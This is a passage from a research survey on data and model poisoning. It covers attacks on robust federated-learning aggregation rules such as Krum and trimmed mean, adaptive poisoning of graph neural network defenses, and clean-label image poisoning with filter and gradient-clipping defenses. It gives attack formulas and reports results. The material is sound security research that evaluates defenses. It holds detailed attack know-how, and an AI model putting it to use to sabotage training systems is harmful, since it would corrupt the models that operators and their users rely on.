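*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Krum as the first rule proven to withstand Byzantine clients in this kind of training. The proof relies on the selected update being close to the honest ones. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, each update is scored by its distances to its 37 nearest neighbors. At most 11 of a malicious update's neighbors are malicious, so at least 26 are honest. To be selected, its distance to the nearest honest update must be at most about 1.2 times the largest distance between two honest updates.

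That distance can be very large. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently in each, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then about $1{,}414\sigma$ apart. An attacker can send the honest average with one parameter changed by $1{,}000\sigma$, and this update is also about $1{,}414\sigma$ from every honest one. The 2018 Bulyan paper described this weakness and added the second step, which checks each parameter separately.

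### Small shifts within the honest spread

All of these rules assume that a harmful update must stand out. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked that assumption by moving every parameter slightly. Each malicious client sends the same vector, whose $j$th entry is

$$\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the clients' values for parameter $j$. The attacker estimates both from the clients it controls and doesn't need to see any honest updates. The rules' designers had claimed to withstand attackers who could see everything.

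Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ by working out how far the attacker can move from the average while still controlling the median. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker needs two honest clients with more extreme values to reach a majority of 26. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than $1.75\sigma$ above the average, so the attacker can use $z=1.75$.

The same vector also defeats Krum. In the idealized case above, with $d$ parameters, the squared distance is about $2d\sigma^2$ between two honest updates, about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$ between a malicious update and an honest one, and zero between malicious copies. At $z=1$, a malicious update is as close to the honest updates as they are to one another, and its zero distance to the other copies gives it the lowest score, so Krum selects it.

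Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients on CIFAR-10, using a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy when all clients were honest. They also tested a backdoor version, in which the malicious clients train on images with a bright square in the corner and keep their updates within $0.2\sigma$ of the average. Their version of trimmed mean keeps the values nearest the median.

| Rule | Share of accuracy lost (20% malicious, $z=1$) | Backdoor success rate (24% malicious) | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
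|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Krum's loss leaves the model with an accuracy of about 20%. Even with 5% malicious clients, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

Plain averaging did best in both tests because it dilutes the attack. When a fifth of the clients shift by $1\sigma$, the average moves by only $0.2\sigma$, whereas Krum's output moves by the full $1\sigma$. Averaging is still unsafe. One client with a crude attack can ruin it, and a more aggressive backdoor succeeded against it 100% of the time on handwritten digits.

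With 10 malicious clients out of 51, the formula for $z$ gives about 0.5, but the accuracy test used a shift about twice that size. The larger shift still did damage, but the argument about the median doesn't explain why.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote the attack as an optimization problem for each rule. The attacker first estimates whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, and records the answers as a vector $s$ of plus and minus signs. Against Krum, a malicious client then submits the model

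$$w_{\text{mal}}=w_{\text{global}}-\lambda s$$

where $w_{\text{global}}$ is the current model. The attacker searches for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects this submission. If the search fails, more malicious clients submit similar models, which gives the first one close neighbors. Against trimmed mean, the attacker exploits the effect in the example above, where low values make the server discard a high honest one and keep a low one.

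Fang and colleagues attacked four robust rules on four real-world datasets and reported that the attacks substantially raised error rates. In tests by Khan and colleagues with 20% malicious clients, the attack cut trimmed mean's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.8% to 42.7%. Fang and colleagues also adapted two defenses against ordinary data poisoning to reject updates that make the model worse on test examples. One stopped the attacks in some cases, but neither was reliable.

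The attack by Fang and colleagues always pushes in a direction made only of signs. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, choose a direction $u$ to suit the dataset and recompute the attack in every round. The malicious update is the honest average $\bar g$ plus the largest shift that the rule accepts:

$$g_{\text{mal}}=\bar g+\gamma u$$

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can use a limit on $\gamma$ that doesn't depend on it. In the "min-max" version, the attacker increases $\gamma$ until the malicious update's greatest distance to an honest update equals the greatest distance between two honest updates. In the idealized case above, this allows a shift of $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, or one standard deviation per parameter on average. Baruch and colleagues used a shift of the same size in their CIFAR-10 test.

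Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks lowered accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. A ratio of 60 presumably means that the earlier attack had barely worked. Khan and colleagues found a smaller gain. They divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, very unevenly among the clients and made 20% of the clients malicious. Trimmed mean reached 86% accuracy with no attack, 59% under the attack by Fang and colleagues, and 51% under the newer one.

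Later work has continued on both attacks and defenses. *PoisonedFL* (2024) argues that all three attacks are weakened because they coordinate malicious clients within each round but not across rounds. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces another attack, more damaging than its predecessors, and warns against regarding existing defenses as secure. New aggregation rules also keep appearing, such as the one in *EnCAgg* (2026).

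### How the proofs survive the attacks

The model fails under these attacks even though the proofs about the defenses still hold. The trimmed mean and the median stay within the range of the honest updates, and Krum's choice stays near the honest updates.

Let $g$ be the correct average and $a$ the rule's output, and suppose a proof guarantees that they are at most $r$ apart. A small step along $a$ improves the model if $a$ points at least partly in the same direction as $g$, which means that $a^\top g$ is positive. The guarantee implies only that

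$$a^\top g\;\ge\;\lVert g\rVert\,\big(\lVert g\rVert-r\big)$$

As long as $g$ is longer than $r$, every step makes progress. Once $g$ is shorter than $r$, the attacker may be able to reverse the direction of training without violating the guarantee. This had already happened in the trimmed-mean example, where the honest average was 0.1 and the server applied −0.27.

For Krum, $r$ is on the order of $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, so it grows with the size of the model and the disagreement among honest clients. The output can be a small distance from the right answer and still point the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 attack, inner product manipulation, that exploits this by sending a negative multiple of the honest updates.

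A proof of convergence guarantees that training eventually settles on a model, but that model may be useless. Baruch and colleagues credit this objection to Bulyan's designers, who had raised it against Krum. Many of the proofs also assume that every client's data come from the same distribution. If the clients are hospitals that treat different kinds of patients, for instance, their honest updates differ more, so a malicious update is harder to distinguish from them.

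### Six weaknesses in 50 defense papers

Khan and colleagues looked at how researchers had tested defenses for federated learning and identified six common weaknesses. (A later section has the counts for centrally trained models.)

| Weakness in the tests | How common | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets, especially MNIST | About 30% of papers | Defenses look stronger |
| The same mix of data on every client | About 50% | Defenses look stronger |
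| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | Attacks look stronger |
| Small-scale settings only | Only 24% tested large networks of devices | Attackers look stronger, and costs stay hidden |
| Simplistic attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% | Defenses look stronger |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% measured results for individual clients | Failures for some clients stay hidden |

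The paper's abstract overstates the share of works that used only MNIST. It gives about 30%, but the paper's own list includes only six such works out of 50, or 12%. About 35 of the 50 used MNIST either alone or, more often, with other datasets.

How much damage an attack does depends heavily on the dataset. When Khan and colleagues repeated the attack by Fang and colleagues on MNIST, trimmed mean lost at most about 2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 28 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST test used FedAvg, in which clients train for a while before sending an update. In FedSGD, which is slower, clients send an update after every step, which gives an attacker many more rounds to do damage.

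Khan and colleagues also tested two newer defenses. One, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Against it, they built an adaptive attack in which each malicious client sends roughly what the server predicts, plus a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. With FedAvg, FLDetector missed every malicious client on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST (characters handwritten by thousands of people), and at least two thirds of them on CIFAR-10.

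The attack worked less consistently with FedSGD, the algorithm FLDetector's developers had used. On CIFAR-10 the detector missed at most 35% of the malicious clients, although it also removed 21% to 37% of the honest ones. On FEMNIST it again missed every malicious client. It also missed all of them there under the older attack by Fang and colleagues once Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the data, so the failure on FEMNIST doesn't depend on an adaptive attack.

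FedRecover is used after an attack has been detected and the malicious clients identified. It rebuilds the model from stored updates, with only occasional new updates from the remaining clients. This restored MNIST accuracy to 91%, compared with 92% before the attack, but accuracy remained 11 percentage points below its pre-attack level on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and removed 30% of the honest ones, accuracy on FEMNIST recovered to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

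In one comparison, simply retraining from scratch with the honest clients gave about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76% with the same amount of communication. FedRecover also needed about 200 GB of storage for one MNIST experiment.

### Seventeen defenses against fifteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defenses against 15 attacks, on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with data divided evenly or unevenly, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Half of the runs seem to have used 24 malicious clients out of 50, more than Krum or Bulyan was designed to handle. The other half used 4 out of 20, within the limits of all four rules. The table shows average accuracy in the second half against the eight attacks that manipulate updates.

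| Rule | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Bulyan | 65.3% | 45.9% | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

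On MNIST, Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging, and trimmed mean did no better. On CIFAR-10, these three rules and the simple median all did at least slightly better than averaging. The median was the most dependable of the four.

The last two rows show newer defenses, DnC and FLTrust. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed DnC in response to their own attacks. It applies the Spectral Signatures method from Case 2 to a random sample of the parameters in the clients' updates. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. Much of FLTrust's success on unevenly divided MNIST data probably comes from the clean data, which the other rules don't have. Neither result involves an attack designed specifically against either defense.

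In the benchmark, one of the earlier breaks, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, did almost nothing on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, even with 24 of 50 clients malicious. Average accuracy across the defenses was 74.4%, compared with 74.7% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift needs manual tuning for each dataset. They also used a much larger network than Baruch and colleagues did, which may partly explain the weak result.

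Random noise and updates with reversed signs were among the most damaging attacks on average, although Khan and colleagues consider them too simple for a serious test. The average includes many defenses that fail against large disturbances, but Zhang and colleagues note that Krum and the median can handle these attacks well. A defense therefore needs to withstand both these simple attacks and more sophisticated ones.

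As in the earlier cases, the defenses did worse against an adaptive backdoor attack than against static ones. Across the benchmark's seven targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 9.0% with Krum and 11.3% with Bulyan, compared with 57.9% with plain averaging. The backdoor that Baruch and colleagues had designed to get past such rules succeeded more often with Krum and Bulyan than with plain averaging.

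### How realistic the attackers are

It is plausible that an attacker could control 20% of the clients when the clients are ten banks, but much less plausible in a network of phones. Khan and colleagues used a language dataset with about 300,000 clients, where 20% would mean taking over about 60,000 devices. When fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues had no effect, even on plain averaging.

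Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, make this objection more broadly. Many attack papers let a fixed number of malicious clients take part in every round, while a real server usually picks clients at random. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four picked. They also consider it impractical that some attacks require access to the honest clients' updates. The attack by Baruch and colleagues doesn't need this access.

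They tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables, with 1% to 10% malicious clients, randomly selected clients, and differences in the clients' data, devices and connections. They averaged the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds instead of measuring it only at the end of training. Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under the usual idealized conditions, but the results depended heavily on the dataset under the more realistic ones. Only one attack remained consistently effective on Texas100, a tabular dataset. On Purchase100, also tabular, one attack reached a high success rate but ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

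This is good evidence that the usual tests overstate the danger to large deployed systems, but we can learn little from it about the four rules. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used plain averaging throughout and reported results only for backdoors, not for the attacks on general accuracy that make up most of this case. Few systems seem to use the rules. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms the researchers surveyed, three offered Krum or Bulyan.

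Krum's designers claimed that it works even when nearly half of the clients are malicious, so a large loss of accuracy with 20% malicious clients counts against that claim, even if no real attacker could control so many phones. Krum and Bulyan are broken within their own threat models, at least on the network that Baruch and colleagues used. Trimmed mean is broken on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, though it held up on MNIST with FedAvg. The evidence against the median is weaker, because its benchmark results are better and come from attacks that mostly weren't designed for it.

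FedRecover is weaker than reported, and so is FLDetector on FEMNIST. The adaptive attack on FLDetector may also be a break in the strict sense, but Khan and colleagues let their attacker see the honest clients' updates, so the grade depends on whether the defense was meant to withstand such an attacker. For an operator with millions of phones, these grades may matter less than the share of clients an attacker could realistically control. A consortium of ten hospitals has more reason to worry, because two compromised members would make up 20% of its clients.

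## Case 5: Seven defenses for networks trained on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbors. In every layer, the network averages each node's vector with its neighbors' vectors and transforms the result. After two layers, the predicted label of a paper depends on every paper within two citations of it. Averaging works well because linked nodes tend to be alike. In Cora ML, a standard dataset of 2,485 papers and 5,069 citations, 80% of the citations join papers on the same topic.

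An attacker who adds or deletes edges changes what goes into those averages. In a test-time attack, the network trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then changes the edges it uses for prediction. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the edges before training. The experiments in this case use a single graph for both training and prediction, with labels for only some of the papers, so the poisoned edges are still there when the trained network classifies the unlabeled papers.

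*GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) gives the example of a paper on peer-to-peer computer networks, which a graph neural network correctly classified as internet technology with 54% confidence. After Zhang and Zitnik added four fake citations linking the paper to artificial intelligence papers and retrained the model, it classified the paper as artificial intelligence.

### How GNNGuard works

Zhang and Zitnik's defense, GNNGuard, relies on an observation from earlier work that the most damaging attacks join nodes with different features and labels. In each layer, it measures the similarity $s_{uv}$ between the vectors of node $u$ and its neighbor $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them. It then gives the neighbor the weight

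$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1}$$

where the sum covers all of $u$'s neighbors and $N_u$ is the number of them with nonzero similarity. The node's own vector gets the remaining $1/(N_u+1)$. GNNGuard also drops the most suspicious edges entirely and carries over part of the weights from one layer to the next, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training. In the released code, an edge goes if its similarity is below 0.1.

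Suppose a paper has two real neighbors, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an attacker adds a fake one with a similarity of 0.05. A plain average over the paper and its three neighbors would give the fake a weight of 25%, but GNNGuard drops it. An attacker who knows this can look for a paper on the wrong topic with a similarity of 0.3. GNNGuard keeps that one and gives it a weight of about 17%, more than two thirds of the 25% it would have without the defense. The attacker can also delete a real citation, which GNNGuard cannot restore.

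Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on poisoned graphs from two existing attacks. Nettack changes edges to make the network misclassify one chosen node, and Metattack lowers accuracy across the whole graph. After Nettack was applied to Cora, a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) with no defense classified 25.0% of the targeted nodes correctly. GNNGuard raised this to 70.5%, compared with 52.5% for the best of three older defenses. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges, accuracy was 53.1% without GNNGuard and 72.9% with it. When it changed 5% of the edges, the difference was only half a percentage point. Both attacks were static, so they did not choose fake neighbors to get past GNNGuard.

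### Choosing seven defenses out of 49

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues modeled their re-evaluation on similar work on image classifiers. They sorted 49 published defenses into categories and chose seven before running any experiments. They took one from each category, or two where a category contained two popular but unrelated ideas, and preferred highly cited defenses with public code.

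| Defense | How it works | Attacks in its original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes that share few features | Test-time |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns | Poisoning |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains the network | Both |
| GRAND | Blanks out the features of random nodes during training and rewards consistent answers | Poisoning |
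| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to dissimilar neighbors or drops them | Poisoning |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as bell curves and gives less weight to features with high variance | Both |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbors with a smooth version of the median | Both |

The selection leaves out adversarial training, in which the network trains on deliberately altered graphs. Ten of the 49 defenses are of this kind, so the results apply only to the other categories. Mujkanovic and colleagues give several reasons for the omission, including that adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from, which a victim of poisoning doesn't have, and that an adaptive poisoning attack against it would take a great deal of computation.

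### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe their method as a recipe for others to follow:

1. Work out how the defense operates. A filter and a changed training procedure need different attacks.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses with simple attacks, such as reusing an altered graph from a similar network or trying every single edge change and keeping the worst.
3. Run an attack that follows the gradient of the defended network.
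4. If part of the defense blocks or distorts the gradient, replace it or switch it off during the search, then restore the full defense for the final test.
5. Choose a better measure of success than the ordinary training loss, which can waste changes on nodes the network already gets wrong.
6. Tune the attack's settings.

Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break in a first version. Its filter simply deletes certain edges, so the attack avoids them.

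SVD-GCN took three days, mostly because of step 4. Its designers had noticed that Nettack's changes mainly affect the weaker patterns in the graph, which the defense throws away. The gradient through this operation is too unstable to follow, so Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each changed edge would survive it. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes are linked, and let $P$ be the projection onto the patterns the defense keeps. A change to the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight

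$$W_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii}+P_{jj})$$

The attack then approximates the filtered altered graph as the filtered clean graph plus the changes, each multiplied by its weight. The strongest patterns depend mostly on a few well-connected nodes, so edges attached to those nodes pass through the filter. In the strongest attacks on overall accuracy, the nodes at the ends of the changed edges had about 20 neighbors on average, compared with two in attacks on the undefended GCN.

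ProGNN took more trial and error to attack. Altered graphs that fooled one trained copy of the network often failed on another that differed only in its random starting values. Attacking several copies at once mostly solved this problem.

### Turning a test-time attack into poison

Test-time attacks take less computation than poisoning attacks, so the simplest way to get a poisoning attack is to train a new network on the graph altered by a test-time attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues used only this method for attacks on single nodes.

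For attacks on overall accuracy, they also optimized the poison directly. Each training step updates the network's weights $\theta$ using the altered graph $\tilde A$:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_{t-1};\tilde A)$$

The attacker traces the effect of every edge through all of these steps to the final error. Metattack does this and changes one edge at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues added a version called Meta-PGD, which assigns a probability to every possible change, adjusts all the probabilities together, then draws 100 graphs and keeps the most damaging one. Because it keeps adjusting the probabilities, it can reverse earlier choices, which Metattack can't do.

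The direct attacks were usually the strongest, but Metattack's performance depended on how it modeled the victim's training. With plain gradient descent it was among the best, but with Adam, a popular training algorithm, it did worse than reusing the test-time graph.

### Results for poisoning and test-time attacks

The attacker knew the data, the network and the defense, and could change a limited number of edges. In the main comparison of overall accuracy, the limit was 5% of the edges at test time, or about 250 in Cora ML, and half that for poisoning. At these limits, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 9% at test time and 24% under poisoning. Random guessing among Cora ML's seven topics would give 14%.

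Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defenses across attack sizes by plotting accuracy against the number of changed edges. They measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph, up to the point where the two cross. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph. A score of 0 means no advantage over ignoring the graph, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table shows scores for attacks on overall accuracy in Cora ML. Static attacks use graphs built against the undefended GCN, and adaptive attacks use graphs built against each defense.

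| Network | Poisoning, static | Poisoning, adaptive | Test-time, static | Test-time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
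| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Against static attacks, all seven defenses beat the undefended network, both under poisoning and at test time. Against adaptive poisoning, only GRAND still beat it, by 0.01. GNNGuard, the best of the seven against static poisoning, did slightly worse than the undefended network. Against adaptive attacks at test time, Soft-Median-GDC kept a clear advantage, and GRAND and RGCN kept a small one.

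Poisoning did more damage than test-time attacks to every network except SVD-GCN, which both kinds of attack defeated almost completely. This may be partly because poisoned edges distort what the network learns and then also distort its predictions.

Few studies allow a direct comparison of poisoning and test-time attacks, because research on the two usually involves different defenses and different teams. Here, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the same seven defenses in both ways. Adapting the attack lowered the defenses' scores by an average of 44% for poisoning and 43% at test time. Static tests were therefore about equally misleading in the two settings, at least for these defenses and this dataset. The researchers report an average drop of 40% across all their experiments, including those on single nodes.

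Many of the defenses did badly with their designers' settings, so to give them a fair chance, Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned both the defenses and the undefended GCN for robustness against adaptive attacks. The scores are still upper limits, since a better attack could lower them further. The defenses' scores are more likely to fall than the GCN's, because many researchers have already attacked the GCN.

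The small differences in the poisoning column don't mean much. A poisoned graph built against ProGNN reduced the undefended GCN's score to 0.10, level with three of the defenses. The ranking also changes with the data. GRAND did better on Citeseer, another citation dataset, than on Cora ML.

### Defenses whose designers had tried to break them

Two of the seven defenses had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers, with very different results. SVD-GCN's designers modified Nettack's changes to pass the filter. This produced a table full of fractional edges, far outside any normal budget, yet the damage looked moderate. The later attack stayed within its budget and broke the defense, so a weak adaptive test can evidently be as misleading as a static one.

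Soft-Median-GDC's designers ran gradient attacks directly on their defense, and it held up best of the seven against test-time attacks. Three of the four researchers behind the re-evaluation had helped design it, so an independent check is useful. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested defenses with adaptive test-time attacks on single nodes. Soft-Median-GDC's aggregation method and two defenses from outside the original seven clearly outperformed the undefended GCN, while the others tested showed no obvious improvement. With larger attack budgets, all three were less accurate than a network that ignores the graph. Hou and colleagues explain that these three defenses limit each outlying neighbor's influence without removing it, so the errors add up as the attacker adds more edges.

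*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) supports the same conclusion for two of the weaker defenses, Jaccard-GCN and RGCN. It found that attacks built against undefended networks were much less effective against these defenses. Attacks that targeted the defenses directly reduced accuracy sharply, in some cases to zero, while changing only slightly more edges.

SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, ProGNN and RGCN are broken against poisoning within their own threat models, at least on Cora ML. The attacks change only edges, and the original tests of these defenses covered poisoning. Jaccard-GCN is broken against test-time attacks, the only kind in its original tests. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC also lost most of their advantage against poisoning on Cora ML, but GRAND did better on Citeseer and Soft-Median-GDC did better at test time, so it would be too strong to call either defense broken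 as a whole.

### Attackers who don't know the defense

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) regard an attacker who doesn't know the defense as the more practical case, and they did not test attacks designed to circumvent a defense's core mechanism. They ran more than 453,000 experiments with attacks on single nodes. Against undefended networks, poisoning again did more damage than test-time attacks. Defenses reduced Nettack's average success rate from 49.1% to 32.2% at test time and from 53.6% to 23.6% for poisoning, so they seemed to work better against poisoning.

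GNNGuard did best on the citation graphs. When the attacker could change one edge, poisoning made it misclassify only 5.9% of the targeted nodes. On Chameleon, a graph in which linked nodes often have different labels, GNNGuard deleted every edge, which left nothing for the attacks to exploit, so its misclassification rate under attack was zero.

These results are relevant to an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in use, but such an attacker can do more damage than the usual static tests suggest. In the experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the poisoned graph built against ProGNN also worked well against all the other networks, and none scored above 0.15. GNNGuard scored 0.26 on the graph built against an undefended GCN and 0.15 on the one built against ProGNN. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of adaptation by building the attack against a different defense. This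 approach was far less effective at test time, when the other networks scored 0.28 to 0.42 on the graph built against ProGNN.

### The altered graphs as a minimum test

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that others could test new defenses on them. If even one graph removes a defense's advantage, the defense isn't robust, and nobody needs to design a new attack to show it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defense is robust. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had contained only the graphs built against the other networks. It scored at least 0.14 on those for poisoning and 0.25 at test time, compared with 0.02 on the graphs built against SVD-GCN itself.

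Some researchers have since tested their own defenses on the collection. Eliasof, Murari and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Graph Neural Networks*, tested a poisoning defense on it alongside the standard attacks. They write that researchers should ideally develop a defense and an adaptive attack together, but that designing the attack is often difficult. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPromptShield*, used the graphs built against four of the seven defenses and called this an adaptive test. None of those graphs was adapted to GPromptShield itself, so the attack on it was static.

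Other recent papers test their own defenses against adaptive attacks. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defense that adds synthetic edges to the training graph, and tests it against a version of Metattack that alters the graph after the defense has added these edges. With 25% of the edges changed, the defense improved accuracy on Citeseer by 3.9%. The paper limits its claim to the attacks and budget it tested. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) also reports separate results for static and adaptive attacks.

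The older kind of comparison is also still common. *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares its method with GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and RGCN under Metattack, and *β-GNN* (2025) ranks defenses by their accuracy under Nettack and Metattack. Beating SVD-GCN in such a comparison is weak evidence of robustness, since an adaptive attacker can push SVD-GCN's accuracy below random guessing.

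## Case 6: Adversarial training and noise as protection against subtly altered training images

The attackers in Case 5 changed the links between data points. An attacker can also change the data points themselves, too slightly for anyone looking through the training set to notice. For photographs, the usual limit is 8 or 16 steps out of 255 for each color value. The labels stay correct, so checking them doesn't help. One of the four defenses in this case filters out suspicious images, and the other three change the training so that altered images have less influence.

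### How altered images mislead a network

The oldest targeted attack in this case is feature collision, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). This method, used in the stop-sign example at the start, places poisoned images close to the target in the latent space. If the victim retrains the whole network, it learns to separate a single poisoned image from the target again. In that setting the attack took 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target. A later variant, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with poisoned images in the latent space.

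Gradient matching also works on networks that the victim trains from scratch. To make a network classify a certain photograph of an otter as a dog, the attacker in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) alters real photographs of dogs until they have the same effect on training as the otter photograph would if it were labeled "dog". Adding the mislabeled otter to the training set would be simpler, but a human checker would notice it.

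In each training step, the network changes its parameters according to the gradient of the loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the otter labeled "dog", and $g_p$ the summed gradient for the altered dogs with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimize

$$1-\frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Each training step that fits the model to the altered dogs then also pushes it toward labeling the otter "dog". On ImageNet, altering 0.1% of the images by at most 8 steps per color value was enough for the attack to work.

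Indiscriminate attacks of this kind alter most or all of the training images, which few attackers other than the dataset's publisher are in a position to do. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests why they work. The attacker might give photographs of dogs faint features that a network associates with cats, so that the network learns to label cat features "dog". The network then fits the altered images almost perfectly but does badly on clean ones, including the originals of the images it was trained on.

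### A vote among neighbors

Feature collision leaves an obvious trace, since the poisoned images lie among images with a different label in the latent space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that uses this trace. For every training image, the filter finds the $k$ nearest neighbors in the latent space and drops the image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

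Suppose two poisoned "frogs" lie among airplanes, and $k=3$. Each has at most one other poisoned frog among its three nearest neighbors, so most of its neighbors are airplanes. In general, poisoned images can't form a majority of the neighbors if $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10, the neighbor filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and none of the attacks succeeded afterward. A filter that drops the images farthest from their class center caught 395 of the 800. The neighbor filter also caught nearly all the poison in convex polytope attacks, but it removed 4.3% of the clean images. Neither type of attack was adapted to evade the filter.

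The vote fails if poisoned images outnumber the clean images around them. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger version of the convex polytope attack, found that most poisoned images pass the filter when they outnumber the clean images in the target's class, which can happen in a small fine-tuning set. Huang, Geiping and colleagues suggest in *MetaPoison* that a neighbor test may also miss their poisoned images, because these lie neither near the target nor among its class. Their attack simulates two steps of the victim's training on 24 networks at different stages and adjusts the poison to steer all of them.

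### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A defense that limits the influence of every training example doesn't need to identify the poison. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. To counter this, they used a training method from privacy research, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, it updates the network with

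$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right)+\text{random noise}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$, so no single example can dominate a step. The noise hides whatever small, consistent pull remains.

The defense worked fairly well against feature collision with a single poisoned example. On a dataset of purchase records, the attack's success rate fell from 46.6% to 9.0% with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 50.0% to 21.2%, but the network lost 15% of its accuracy.

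With clipping alone, attackers who could add several poisoned examples still succeeded more than 94% of the time on the purchase records, though they needed about five examples on average instead of one. Adding enough noise to bring the success rate down to 7.1% reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

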